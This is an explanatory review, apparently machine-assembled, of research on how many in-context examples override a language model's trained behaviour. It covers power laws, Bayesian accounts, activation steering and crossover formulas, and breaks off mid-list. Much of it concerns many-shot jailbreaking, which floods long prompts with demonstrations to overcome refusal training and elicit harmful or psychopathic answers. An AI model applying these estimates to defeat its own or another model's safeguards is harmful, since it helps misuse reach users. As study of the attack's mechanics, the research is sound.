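# How many in-context examples it takes to override a language model's trained behaviour

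## Demonstrations, defaults and what counts as an override

A large language model can pick up a behaviour from examples in its prompt, even one that its training made very unlikely. After enough examples of the new behaviour, a model that normally labels praise "positive" may label it "negative", and one that normally answers personality questions mildly may answer them like a psychopath. The number of examples needed varies enormously, partly because models differ and partly because researchers measure the change in different ways, so the basic terms need careful definition.

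### How training and the prompt shape an answer

A language model takes a text and computes the probability of every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To write an answer, it draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The text it starts from is the prompt. In a chat application, the prompt contains the developer's instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation, including the model's own replies, and the latest question. Someone with direct access to the model can also write those earlier replies by hand, as most experiments on this subject do.

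The probabilities come from training, which has two main phases. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the first, pre-training, as adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicts well how books, news articles, code and forum conversations continue. The result is a base model. Post-training then uses dialogues between a user and an assistant to adjust the weights further, making helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful ones less likely. Developers do this by having the model imitate chosen conversations, by training it on pairs of better and worse replies, or by reinforcement learning, which rewards good replies. Before post-training, the open models described in *Olmo 3* (2025) went through up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pre-training, 100 billion tokens of more specialised text, and a last stage of 50 or 100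 billion tokens that extended the length of text they can handle to about 65,000 tokens.

A language model's weights stay fixed after training, but its answers still change with its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, studied this in GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights, by varying the number of demonstrations in the prompt. A demonstration, or shot, is one worked example, usually a question with an answer that shows the desired behaviour. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives the example of a prompt that lists some words with their translations, then a word without one, which the model translates by continuing the pattern. A zero-shot prompt has no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one, and a few-shot prompt has a handful or a few dozen. On TriviaQA, a test made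 up of quiz questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no demonstrations, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with a few-shot prompt. Marks and colleagues recall a 2021 experiment in which fourteen sample conversations in the prompt turned a base model into a rudimentary assistant without any post-training.

Brown and colleagues were limited by GPT-3's context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. It held 2,048 tokens, enough for 10 to 100 demonstrations. Windows were still only about 4,000 tokens long at the start of 2023, according to Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), and a little over a year later some had reached a million. Million-token windows are now ordinary. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* lists them for Claude Fable 5.2 and most other recent Claude models, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives a window of 1,050,000 tokens. At 200 tokens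 per demonstration, GPT-3 had room for ten, and a million-token window has room for 5,000. Prompts with dozens to thousands of demonstrations are called many-shot, and *Towards Compute-Optimal Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Golchin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) attributes their feasibility directly to long windows. Accuracy and recall fall as a prompt grows, so a thousand demonstrations may affect a model's behaviour through the prompt's length as well as through the evidence they provide.

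### Defaults

A model's default is what it does when the prompt contains no demonstrations, and can be treated as a probability distribution over answers. If one model labels a friendly review "positive" 99 times in 100 and another does so 999,999 times in a million, both have the same usual answer, but demonstrations must change the odds by a much larger factor to override the second model's default.

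Some defaults are meanings and facts learned in pre-training. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) calls such a default a "pre-training preference" and identifies it with the model's zero-shot predictions. Researchers usually oppose it by flipping the labels in the demonstrations. In one task from *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), the model reads a series of steps and has to reply "No" if they lead back to the starting point and "Yes" if they do not. Prompting with demonstrations alone did badly on this task, even though it requires the same reasoning as the ordinary version and only swaps the meanings of the two answers.

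Even within one model, some factual defaults can be stronger than others. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) presented models with text that contradicted the answers they would otherwise give. A Llama model followed the text on 83% of the questions it had got wrong without it, but on only 57% of those it had got right. The paper attributes this gap to correct answers tending to be facts the model has encoded well. That is plausible, but the gap was small and statistically insignificant in the other three models, DeepSeek, Claude and GPT-5.5. The contradicting text also consisted of statements rather than demonstrations, so the result bears on the strength of the default but not on how many examples are needed to override it.

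A chat model's trained character is a different sort of default. A model asked whether it would say "I'll do whatever it takes to get what I want" usually answers as a considerate assistant would, although pre-training also taught it to continue a villain's speech. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to play 275 roles and compared each model's internal activity in those roles with its activity when speaking as itself. The default assistant was near one end of the main dimension along which the roles differed, close to roles such as consultant and reviewer and far from ghosts and bards. They found nearly the same dimensions in the one base model they examined. They concluded that post-training moves a model to a region of characters that already existed and "only loosely tethers" it there. If so, examples that demonstrate another character draw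 on an ability the model already has.

Refusal is the trained habit of declining requests that look dangerous or illegal. This section treats it separately from the assistant's character, although it could be included there, because developers deliberately train it and attackers deliberately target it. Many-shot jailbreaking is the main example of such an attack here. A refusal that a user sees may not come from the model's weights. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* describes safety classifiers that can decline a request independently of the model's own judgement. Claude Mythos 5, which has the same capabilities and a limited release, lacks these classifiers. An experiment on a product with such classifiers measures the model and classifiers together, so its result may differ considerably from the effect of the same demonstrations on the model alone.

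### Overriding a default and learning a skill

Demonstrations can also teach a model to do something it could not do before, or could do only poorly. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, gave models classification tasks with large sets of possible labels and found that performance on many of them kept improving with thousands of demonstrations. Much of the information in those prompts is about which label goes with which sort of text. In an override, by contrast, the model can already produce the behaviour, and the demonstrations make it more likely than the default.

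Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, created this situation deliberately. They used further training to suppress a capability that a model already had, then restored it with demonstrations under conditions that their mathematical model predicted. Since the model had the capability before the suppression, the demonstrations cannot have been its source. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, used the simpler method of selecting suitable behaviours. They chose ones to which a model gives a low probability but which a capable model could carry out accurately, such as answering yes-or-no questions as a narcissist would, and which they expected to reach nearly 100% within 128 demonstrations.

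Models can learn flipped labels from demonstrations. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships* tested consistent flips and found that accuracy rose well above guessing. Models learned ordinary labels fastest, arbitrary labels more slowly and flipped labels slowest. Arbitrary and flipped labels both require a new mapping, but only flipped labels have an established meaning that conflicts with it, so the difference in speed roughly indicates how much the default slows learning. An earlier paper, *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), had given some reason to doubt that demonstrations could override meanings at all. It replaced the labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that performance barely fell across 12 models, including GPT-3. This suggested that models used the examples to identify the task, the possible labels and the format, while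 the pairing of question and answer hardly mattered. A model that ignored the pairing entirely could never adopt flipped labels. However, random labels contradict the default without offering a consistent alternative, so the result didn't show how models would respond to consistent flips.

### Three measures of an override

The most sensitive measure looks at probabilities directly. An experimenter writes down the response that the demonstrations point to and reads off the probability that the model gives it. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is minus the logarithm of that probability. Anil, Durmus and colleagues, in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, define it for a prompt with n demonstrations as the average, over many prompts and test questions, of

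−log P(a\* | q₁, a₁, …, qₙ, aₙ, q\*)

where each q and a are the question and answer of a demonstration, q\* is the new question and a\* is the response of interest. Certainty gives an NLL of zero, and the less likely the response, the higher the number. The power law that many of these experiments report is a relation between this quantity and n.

A more direct method is to let the model write answers and record the share that show the demonstrated behaviour, using exact match, a classifier or another model to identify them. This response rate is closer to what a user would notice.

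The crossover point is the number of demonstrations at which the demonstrated behaviour becomes more likely than the default, or than whatever else it competes with. Bigelow and colleagues compute it from probabilities. In their yes-or-no tests, the probability of the demonstrated answer rises along an S-shaped curve with more demonstrations, and the crossover point is where it passes one half.

An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ. Suppose a question has only two possible answers, the default and the demonstrated one, and the probability of the demonstrated answer grows as follows.

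| Demonstrations | Probability of the demonstrated answer | NLL | Expected count in 1,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 13.8 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 9.2 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 4.6 | 10 |
| 300 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 400 |
| 400 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 600 |

Between 0 and 100 demonstrations, the probability of the answer rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The NLL falls by 9.2, more than two thirds of its fall over the whole table, yet someone who sampled 100 replies would still have a better than one-in-three chance of never seeing the answer. Between 300 and 400 demonstrations, the NLL falls by only 0.4, while the rate climbs by 20 percentage points and the crossover occurs. An experimenter would therefore report a strong effect from the first hundred demonstrations using the NLL column, but close to none using the table's last column. Anil and colleagues prefer log-probabilities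 for studying trends because sampling misses changes in behaviour that is still rare. However, they had to leave Google DeepMind's models out of one comparison because the probabilities were not available.

Two models can have the same average NLL but show the demonstrated behaviour at very different rates. Suppose one model gives the demonstrated answer with certainty on half the questions and with a probability of one in a million on the rest, while another gives it with a probability of one in a thousand on every question. Both have an average NLL of 6.9, but the first shows the behaviour in half its answers and the second in 0.1% of them. NLL also depends on a response's length and exact wording. If a model gives each token of a 300-token response a probability of one half, the response has an NLL of about 208, even if the model would readily write some other paragraph to the same effect.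 It therefore makes sense to track the NLL of a fixed set of responses as demonstrations accumulate, but not to compare the NLL of a one-word answer with that of an essay.

The rate depends on how the model selects its words. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, ran their main tests at temperature zero, where the model always outputs its most probable token. If it has two one-word answers to choose from, it therefore gives one with a probability of 51% every time. Camassa and Shiller also define the crossover differently from Bigelow and colleagues. They gave models a written instruction, followed by up to 50 turns in which the assistant did something else, and recorded the smallest tested number of turns at which the model obeyed the instruction in half the trials or fewer. They tested twelve numbers, including 31 and 43 but none in between, so a reported crossover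 of 43 could lie anywhere from 32 to 43.

The counts in that study vary widely, even with one definition and one experimental design. When the instruction was to repeat a fixed phrase, four of the 13 models had crossed over after a single contrary turn, but Llama 3.3 70B had not done so after 50. GPT-5.2 was one of the four, yet it took 43 turns to cross over when the task called for full replies, such as translations or code. That gap appeared without changing the default or replacing the response rate with an NLL. The number of examples needed to override a model's training can therefore differ by a factor of forty when the default, model, type of demonstration or measure changes.

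## The power law that links the number of demonstrations to their influence

For a single model and a single behaviour, the influence of demonstrations usually grows regularly enough to fit with a short equation. Anil and colleagues found that the NLL of the demonstrated response falls as the number of demonstrations, n, rises:

NLL = C n^(−a) + K

This is a power law because n is raised to a fixed power. K is the value that the NLL approaches as n grows without limit. C is how far the NLL lies above K at one demonstration, since 1 raised to any power is 1. The exponent a sets how fast this excess shrinks. Multiplying n by ten divides the excess by 10^a.

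If K is zero, taking logarithms of both sides gives

log NLL = log C − a log n

When K is zero, the power law is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, where each equal step multiplies a quantity by the same factor. The slope is −a and the height at n = 1 is log C, so C (or its logarithm) is called the intercept. If K is positive, the line bends and levels off at K.

Anil and colleagues treat the intercept as a measure of how unlikely the behaviour is before any demonstrations. That is only roughly right, because the equation gives an infinite NLL at n = 0. In their tests of five chat models on questions about psychopathic traits, the points also settled onto a straight line only after enough demonstrations. They tried a second version that stays finite:

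NLL = C (1 + n/n_c)^(−a) + K

In this bounded version, the NLL starts at C + K, and the curve approaches an ordinary power law once n is much larger than the fitted number n_c. It described the psychopathy answers well even for small n, though Anil and colleagues concede that the extra parameter may be the only reason. When Arora and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 5% of the points on curves from small models trained on synthetic data, the bounded version predicted the remaining points with nearly twice the error of the ordinary one.

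A positive floor can come from randomness in the data rather than from the model's trained behaviour. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (2025) analyses the simple case of a model trained on sequences of flips from coins with many different biases. Given a new coin, the model must estimate its bias from the flips so far. Its average loss (the NLL of the next flip) approaches a floor set by the randomness of the coins, and after n flips the excess is about 1/(2n). In the notation above, C is 0.5 and a is 1. For a fair coin the floor is 0.69. Small transformers, the type of network behind language models, matched this prediction when trained on many coins. Free-form replies probably have a floor for a similar reason, because examples can't determine the exact words of the next reply.

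### How many demonstrations a given change needs

Suppose C = 10, a = 0.5 and K = 0. The NLL is then 10 at one demonstration and 10/√100 = 1 at a hundred. To find the number of demonstrations for any other target, subtract K from both sides of the law, divide by C and raise both sides to the power −1/a:

n = (C / (target − K))^(1/a)

The formula works only for targets above K, because K is a floor that the curve never reaches. The table shows how changing one number at a time affects the example.

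| C | a | K | NLL at 1 demonstration | NLL at 100 | Demonstrations needed for an NLL of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0 | 20 | 2 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 3.2 | 10,000 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.5 | 1.5 | 400 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 11.2 | 2.2 | never |

Doubling the intercept C multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by 2^(1/a), which is four in this example. Halving the exponent a squares the number, so a hundred becomes ten thousand. Raising C multiplies the number by the same factor for every target, while lowering a multiplies it by a factor that grows as the target gets harder. Anil and colleagues were therefore troubled to find that safety training raised the intercept but left the exponent almost unchanged. Raising K can make a target unreachable. With K = 1.2, the typical probability of the response never exceeds exp(−1.2), or about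 0.30.

A small error in the exponent also causes a large error in long extrapolations. With C = 10 and K = 0, reaching an NLL of 0.1 takes 10,000 demonstrations if the exponent is 0.5 and about 28,000 if it is 0.45. An estimate of the exponent from a few dozen demonstrations could easily be off by 0.05.

### From NLL to behaviour

The "typical probability" of 0.30 is a geometric mean, because the NLL averages the logarithms of probabilities over many questions. The share of answers that show the behaviour depends on the ordinary mean, which is never smaller and can be much larger. For example, if a model gives the demonstrated answer with certainty on 90% of questions and with a probability of about six in a million on the rest, its average NLL is 1.2 and its geometric mean is 0.30, even though its success rate is 90%.

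For long replies, the probability of one particular harmful reply can be far lower than the rate at which the model gives harmful replies. With 64 demonstrations of compliance, Claude 2.0 gave harmful replies to between 14% and 37% of the requests in Anil and colleagues' four categories of misuse. Yet the NLL of the harmful reply they had written in advance was still around 400, a probability of about 10^(−174). The two figures are compatible because the NLL covers only that exact wording, and the model could comply in countless others.

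*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2025) uses the average NLL per token rather than the total, which makes the numbers easier to read. If all the replies have the same length, this divides C and K by that length and leaves the exponent unchanged. Exponents are therefore easier to compare than intercepts between a study that uses the total and one that uses the average.

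The equation also shows when a smooth decline in NLL will look like a sudden change in behaviour. For one question with one fixed answer and K = 0, the probability of the answer is exp(−C n^(−a)). Doubling n raises this probability most when the NLL is around 1, where the probability is 0.37, and less than a tenth as much when the NLL is around 5. The change looks more abrupt when the exponent a is larger. Going from a probability of 1% to 50% takes about 44 times as many demonstrations if a is 0.5, but fewer than three times as many if a is 2, whatever the value of C.

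At temperature zero, the gradual change in the model's answers becomes a sudden switch. In the original example, with C = 10, a = 0.5 and only two possible one-word answers, the model would give the default every time at 208 demonstrations and the demonstrated answer every time at 209, although the NLL of the demonstrated answer would fall by less than 0.002. The S-shaped curves that Bigelow and colleagues measured on Llama 3.1 8B show the same switch happening more gradually.

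### Harmless tasks and models of different sizes

Anil and colleagues discovered the law while studying jailbreaks, then tested whether it also held on tasks unrelated to jailbreaking. They gave the base model of Anthropic's Claude 2.0 demonstrations from six ordinary question sets, including TriviaQA, LogiQA (logic problems), Winogrande (ambiguous pronouns) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The negative log-likelihood of the correct answers again fell approximately as a power law in the number of demonstrations. They took this as some evidence that many-shot jailbreaking works by the same mechanism as other in-context learning. If so, developers would find it hard to remove the vulnerability without damaging in-context learning in general. The evidence is indirect, however, because different mechanisms could produce similar curves.

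"Many-shot Jailbreaking" also compared models of several sizes from the Claude 2.0 family, all trained with reinforcement learning. Larger models had larger exponents, so they needed fewer demonstrations to reach a given probability of the harmful answer. Taken alone, this would mean larger models are easier to override.

An appendix to the same paper complicates this. For TruthfulQA and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers used an older family of models with up to 52 billion weights. They fitted all sizes at once with a sum of two terms:

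NLL = C_n (1 + n/n_c)^(−a_n) + C_N (1 + N/N_c)^(−a_N)

N is the number of weights in the model. The number of demonstrations appears only in the left-hand term, so every model size has the same exponent a_n, and a larger model differs only by having a lower floor. The equation closely fitted both sets but not the psychopathy questions. Larger models were better at the mathematics with any number of demonstrations, but they didn't learn faster from each additional one. Whether size raises the exponent seems to depend on the task, and the paper doesn't explain which tasks show this effect.

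### Tests since 2024

Those models are several generations old, but later work has confirmed the basic shape on newer, mostly small models. Ackerman and Panickssery tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 48 demonstrations, using 100 target questions per data set and adding two demonstrations at a time, so that each longer prompt contained the shorter one. The NLL of both harmful answers and insults fell along a power law. Bigelow and colleagues, who also tested Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, modelled the same kind of growth with a slightly different equation and predicted held-out probabilities with an average correlation of 0.98. Their equation fitted averages over many prompts better than it fitted the raw data, so a power law may describe a model's average response to 50 demonstrations well but predict its response to one particular set of 50 poorly.

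The most recent fits come from video generation. *Video models are in-context learners* (Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Google's Gemini Omni 1.1 could scramble the colours of a new picture by following before-and-after examples. Without examples, the model did no better than leaving the picture unchanged, even though the prompt stated the rule. With examples, its error fell, and a power law accounted for 86% of the variance. This is limited evidence for a power law, because the prompts held only a handful of examples and many flattening curves would fit so few points. The study also measured error in the picture rather than NLL.

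On some other tasks in the same study, adding examples eventually made the models perform worse. When they had to simulate a ball rolling past obstacles, error was lowest with two or three examples and rose with more. Hochlehnert and colleagues suggest that the models were blending scenes from different examples, or that fitting more pictures into one frame left too little detail in each. A power law with positive C and a can only fall as examples are added, so it can't describe this rise in error.

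Language models sometimes show the same reversal. *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025) compared several models with 4 to 128 randomly chosen demonstrations. Performance on open-ended tasks tended to keep improving. But on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, Qwen2.5-7B was the best model with 4 demonstrations and the worst with 128. No other model showed this reversal, and selecting the demonstrations better didn't prevent it. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) found a more familiar pattern in 12 versions of Llama 2, where the first few demonstrations helped most and later ones added little. Extra demonstrations helped more with arithmetic than with translation or common-sense questions. Both papers measured task performance, which can stall or drop while the NLL of a correct answer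 is still improving, so they don't refute the law, but they do show that it is unsafe to assume more demonstrations always produce more of the demonstrated behaviour.

### Where the law might come from

Anil and colleagues propose a mechanism based on attention heads, the parts of a model that draw on earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The best-known kind is the induction head, which *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes as two heads in different layers that work together to complete repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the pair makes the model more likely to predict B. A prompt in which every question gets the same kind of answer is also a repeated pattern, though a more abstract one.

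Their appendix derives a power law from a simplified model of this process. In a prompt that lists things with their colours, for example, information about the demonstration "grass→green" first collects at its last token, "green". A single attention head then attends equally to the last tokens of all the demonstrations and averages the information there. The rest of the model answers the new question using only that average. An induction head that continues a string of identical tokens is a special case of this simplified model.

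The power law follows from how averages behave. The average over n randomly chosen demonstrations differs from the average over all possible ones by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n. These differences point in all directions, so they cancel out to a first approximation, leaving an effect that depends on their squares, which shrink like 1/n. The expected success rate therefore approaches its limit as a power law with an exponent of 1, and so does the NLL, provided that limit is not zero. The marker at the start of the text may also contribute, because its share of the head's attention falls like 1/n too.

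Anil and colleagues left testing this mechanism in real models to future work. The derivation gives an exponent of 1 for every model and task, but the exponents they measured varied with model size. The remaining 1/n term can be positive or negative, depending on how the later layers respond to the average, so the derivation explains how quickly the success rate would approach its limit but not why demonstrations should raise it.

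Experiments on real models support the idea that some heads gather information from every demonstration, but they point to a smaller role for induction heads. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), the heads with the most influence on GPT-J's few-shot answers attended most strongly to the output of each demonstration, much as the simplified model assumes. Yet several of them did not behave like induction heads on random repeated text. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Accuracy dropped sharply without the function-vector heads, which encode the task. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads while sparing the main function-vector heads did about as little damage as disabling heads at random. Many function-vector heads had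 started out as induction heads earlier in training, so models may learn simple copying as a step towards the more abstract skill. The prompts contained ten demonstrations of ordinary tasks, and different heads could matter after hundreds of demonstrations of an unwelcome behaviour.

Copying can produce a power law without any averaging. *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems* (2024) found that language models' error in predicting a numerical series falls as a power law as the series gets longer. Zhang and Gilpin (2025), in *Context parroting*, reproduced such a law with a short program that contains no neural network. It searches the series for the earlier stretch most similar to the latest one and copies whatever came next. They ran it on 135 chaotic systems, and its error fell as a power law because a longer record is more likely to contain a close match. The exponent was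 roughly one divided by the dimension of the set of states that the system visits, or about 0.5 for a two-dimensional set.

Demonstrations in a prompt are very different from measurements of a chaotic system, so this doesn't identify the mechanism in language models. But it does make a straight line on logarithmic axes weak evidence for any particular mechanism. It also suggests that an exponent could reflect how varied the demonstrations are, as well as how quickly the model learns from them.

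## Prior odds, accumulated evidence and the crossover point

The power law summarises measured curves, but it doesn't explain why a behaviour starts out unlikely or why each new example makes it more likely. Several researchers explain both with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability given new evidence. On this account, a model's answer is a blend of what the default and demonstrated behaviours would each produce. Training sets the starting proportions, and each demonstration shifts them towards the behaviour that predicted it better.

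### Exact updating

The prior odds are the probability of the demonstrated behaviour divided by that of the default, before any demonstration. Each demonstration multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the demonstrated answer under the demonstrated behaviour divided by its probability under the default. If a psychopathic character would answer "Yes" to some question 90% of the time and the usual assistant would do so 45% of the time, a demonstration with the answer "Yes" has a likelihood ratio of 2. After n demonstrations with the same ratio r,

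odds = prior odds × r^n

The crossover comes when the odds reach 1. If each demonstration doubles the odds, prior odds of one in a million take 20 demonstrations to overcome, because 2^20 is just over a million. Prior odds of one in a billion take 30, so a default that is a thousand times stronger takes only ten more demonstrations to override. If the evidence is weaker and each demonstration multiplies the odds by only 1.1, the same two defaults take 145 and 218 demonstrations.

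Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum:

log odds = log prior odds + n log r

The log odds rise in a straight line and pass zero at the crossover, so the probability of the demonstrated behaviour, 1 / (1 + exp(−log odds)), follows an S-shaped curve. If the odds start at one in a million and double with each demonstration, the probability is only 0.1% after 10 demonstrations, but 12% after 17 and 89% after 23.

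Real models usually accumulate evidence more slowly than this, so the two main attempts to fit the account to data each add a parameter that slows the accumulation.

### A Bayesian law and its rivals

Arora and colleagues start from a learner that knows several tasks, gives each a prior weight and reweights them by Bayes' rule after every example. They simplify by treating all the examples as identical. For two tasks, the demonstrated one (with subscript 1) and the alternative (with subscript 0), the probability of the demonstrated answer after n examples is

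P(n) = (w₁ p₁^(En+1) + w₀ p₀^(En+1)) / (w₁ p₁^(En) + w₀ p₀^(En))

Here w₁ and w₀ are the prior weights of the two tasks, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the demonstrated answer under each task. When the efficiency factor E is 1, the law is exact updating. When E is 0.1, ten demonstrations count as one, so the earlier calculation requires 200 examples instead of 20. As n grows, P(n) approaches p₁, so the demonstrated answer can't become more likely than p₁.

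They compared this law with the ordinary power law, the bounded power law and a logistic curve in the logarithm of n. The synthetic data came from small models trained from scratch, and the real data from seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 billion to 405 billion weights. The table gives each law's typical error as a percentage of the average probability it had to match.

| Law | Synthetic data, whole curve | Synthetic data, extrapolating from the first 5% | Real models, whole curve |
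|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 2.8 | 4.9 | 16.3 |
| Power | 2.7 | 6.2 | 16.8 |
| Bounded power | 2.7 | 11.4 | 16.4 |
| Logistic | 2.7 | 8.1 | 16.0 |

The laws performed similarly when fitted to the whole curve, and most of the differences on real models were not statistically significant. The Bayesian law was clearly better at extrapolating from the first 5% of the synthetic curves, but the ordinary power law did slightly better on average when given the first 10%, with an error of 4.2% against 4.4%.

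The averages for real models also combine tasks with very different errors. On yes-or-no questions about psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, the Bayesian law's error for Llama 3.1 8B was about 2%. On a jailbreaking set, where the law predicted the probability that a reply to a harmful request opens with "Here is how", its error ranged from 19% for the same model to 121% for Gemma 2B. The other laws did about as badly or worse. Arora and colleagues conclude that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but do not prove it, because non-Bayesian curves fit equally well.

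### What further training changes in the law

The Bayesian law has the advantage of interpretable parameters. If post-training only makes a behaviour rarer, the prior weight should fall while the efficiency and the ceiling stay the same. If post-training removes the model's ability to produce the behaviour, the ceiling should fall too.

Arora and colleagues tested this on their synthetic models, which had up to 114 million weights. The training documents came in equal shares from five hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes that emit symbols. The researchers then trained the language models further on the output of one process alone. The fitted prior shifted abruptly towards that process once the amount of further training passed a threshold, which was higher for larger models. Small amounts mostly moved the prior, but larger amounts also lowered the probabilities the language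 models assigned to correct symbols from the other four processes, which suggests a real loss of knowledge.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs, reduced the probabilities for all five processes, including the preferred one, and all four laws fitted worse as training went on. Describing post-training as a change of prior therefore suits light fine-tuning better than preference optimisation, at least in models this small.

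Arora and colleagues' last experiment compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Instruct had lower priors on the three personality traits and on harmful replies, yet in both versions the fitted weight on the demonstrated behaviour eventually approached 100%. They take this as evidence that instruction tuning "merely modifies the prior over tasks and not task knowledge".

The paper's fitted values don't support the word "merely". On the personality questions, the efficiency was between 0.03 and 0.07 for Instruct and between 0.11 and 0.16 for the base model. On the jailbreaking set, Instruct's was higher, at 0.035 against 0.015 for the base model. The ceiling for the harmful opening was 0.39 in Instruct and 0.85 in the base model, so even unlimited demonstrations would have left Instruct less likely to begin that way. The individual values deserve little weight, because they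 come from one pair of models and different combinations of parameters can often fit the data about equally well. There is stronger evidence that a lower prior delayed the demonstrated behaviour without preventing it.

### Discounted evidence and the crossover formula

In Arora and colleagues' law, every demonstration adds the same amount of evidence. Bigelow and colleagues slow the accumulation in a different way, by having each demonstration add less than the one before. The total from n demonstrations then grows in proportion to n^(1−α), with α between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, a hundred demonstrations provide ten times the evidence of one.

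They also include activation steering, a way to change a model's behaviour without changing its prompt or its weights. They ran the model on questions paired with answers that matched a character and on the same questions with answers that didn't, then averaged the difference in internal activity at one layer. Adding a multiple of that difference to the layer's activity while the model runs makes the character more likely, and subtracting it makes the character less likely. In their account, steering shifts the prior, while demonstrations supply evidence. The two simply add up:

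log odds = a m + b + g n^(1−α)

Here b is the log prior odds, g is the evidence in the first demonstration, m is the strength of the steering and a is the effect of one unit of it (unrelated to the a in the power law). Setting the log odds to zero gives the crossover point:

n\* = (−(a m + b) / g)^(1/(1−α))

Without steering, b = −6, g = 1 and α = 0.5 put the crossover at 6², or 36 demonstrations. Doubling b to −12 raises it to 144. With b = −6, steering that adds 2 to the log odds would lower the crossover to 16, and steering that subtracts 2 would raise it to 64. The crossover is very sensitive to α, as the next table shows for g = 1 and no steering.

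| b | Prior odds | Crossover if α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1 in 403 | 6 | 36 | 1,296 |
| −12 | 1 in about 163,000 | 12 | 144 | 20,736 |

The two Bayesian laws therefore give different estimates of how many more demonstrations are needed when a developer makes a behaviour rarer. Lowering the odds from 1 in 403 to 1 in 163,000 doubles the number under Arora and colleagues' law, whatever the efficiency. Under the discounted law, it quadruples the number if α is 0.5 and multiplies it by 16 if α is 0.75.

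The α that Bigelow and colleagues fit describes the log odds, and it should not be read as the exponent of a power law in the NLL. They do derive the discount by assuming that the NLL of successive examples falls as a power law with exponent α, and then summing those NLLs. But well past the crossover, the NLL of the demonstrated answer under their equation shrinks like exp(−g n^(1−α)), which is eventually faster than any power law. A larger power-law exponent also means faster learning, whereas a larger α means that evidence accumulates more slowly.

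### How well the formula predicts crossovers

The main tests used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five characters, based on psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. Each character had 1,000 questions asking whether the model would say a given statement. The answer that fitted the character was "Yes" for half and "No" for the rest, so a model could not succeed by always agreeing. Bigelow and colleagues tested 25 different numbers of demonstrations from 0 to 128, with 100 random sequences for each. They fitted the four parameters to average probabilities at 29 steering strengths.

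The predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at r = 0.97. The correlation was also 0.97 for Gemma 2 9B, and 0.91 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These results are impressive for an equation with four parameters, but the test was easier than it may appear because the held-out data were steering strengths next to those used for fitting, with the same characters and the same range of demonstrations. Predicting from a model's response to 10 demonstrations whether 500 would push it past the crossover point is harder, and these results don't show whether the equation can do it. Correlation also ignores constant errors of scale, so predictions that were all double the observed values could still have a correlation of 1.

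Narcissism needed more demonstrations to reach the crossover point than the other characters did, and steering affected it less. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that its questions give a weaker signal, which would mean a smaller g in the equation. Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model, began to match the characters after only a few examples, and the equation fitted it as well as it fitted the small models. The equation fitted less well for harmless traits that the model already tended to show, such as an interest in science, where the correlation between predicted and measured probabilities fell to 0.87.

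In a flipped-label experiment, the model had to label the sentiment of financial news sentences under a scheme that rotated the meanings of "positive", "neutral" and "negative". The equation's predictions correlated with the measured probabilities at 0.96, even though the equation assumes two competing behaviours and this task has three labels. Llama 3.1 8B needed considerably more demonstrations for this task than for the characters.

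The effects of steering and demonstrations add up only when steering is moderate. They added up at steering strengths between −3 and 3 for the psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism questions, and between −1.5 and 1.5 for the two nihilist characters. Much stronger steering pushed the answers towards an even split between "Yes" and "No", however many demonstrations the prompt contained. The idea that steering changes a prior therefore summarises moderate steering well, but it is not a general description of what happens inside the model.

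### The argument that a long enough context always wins

In both laws, the evidence grows without limit while the prior stays fixed, so enough demonstrations will overcome any default. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a general version of this claim. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model's distribution over texts is a mixture of a well-behaved component and an ill-behaved one, and a prompt reweights the two by Bayes' rule.
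2. The ill-behaved component has some weight w above zero, however small.
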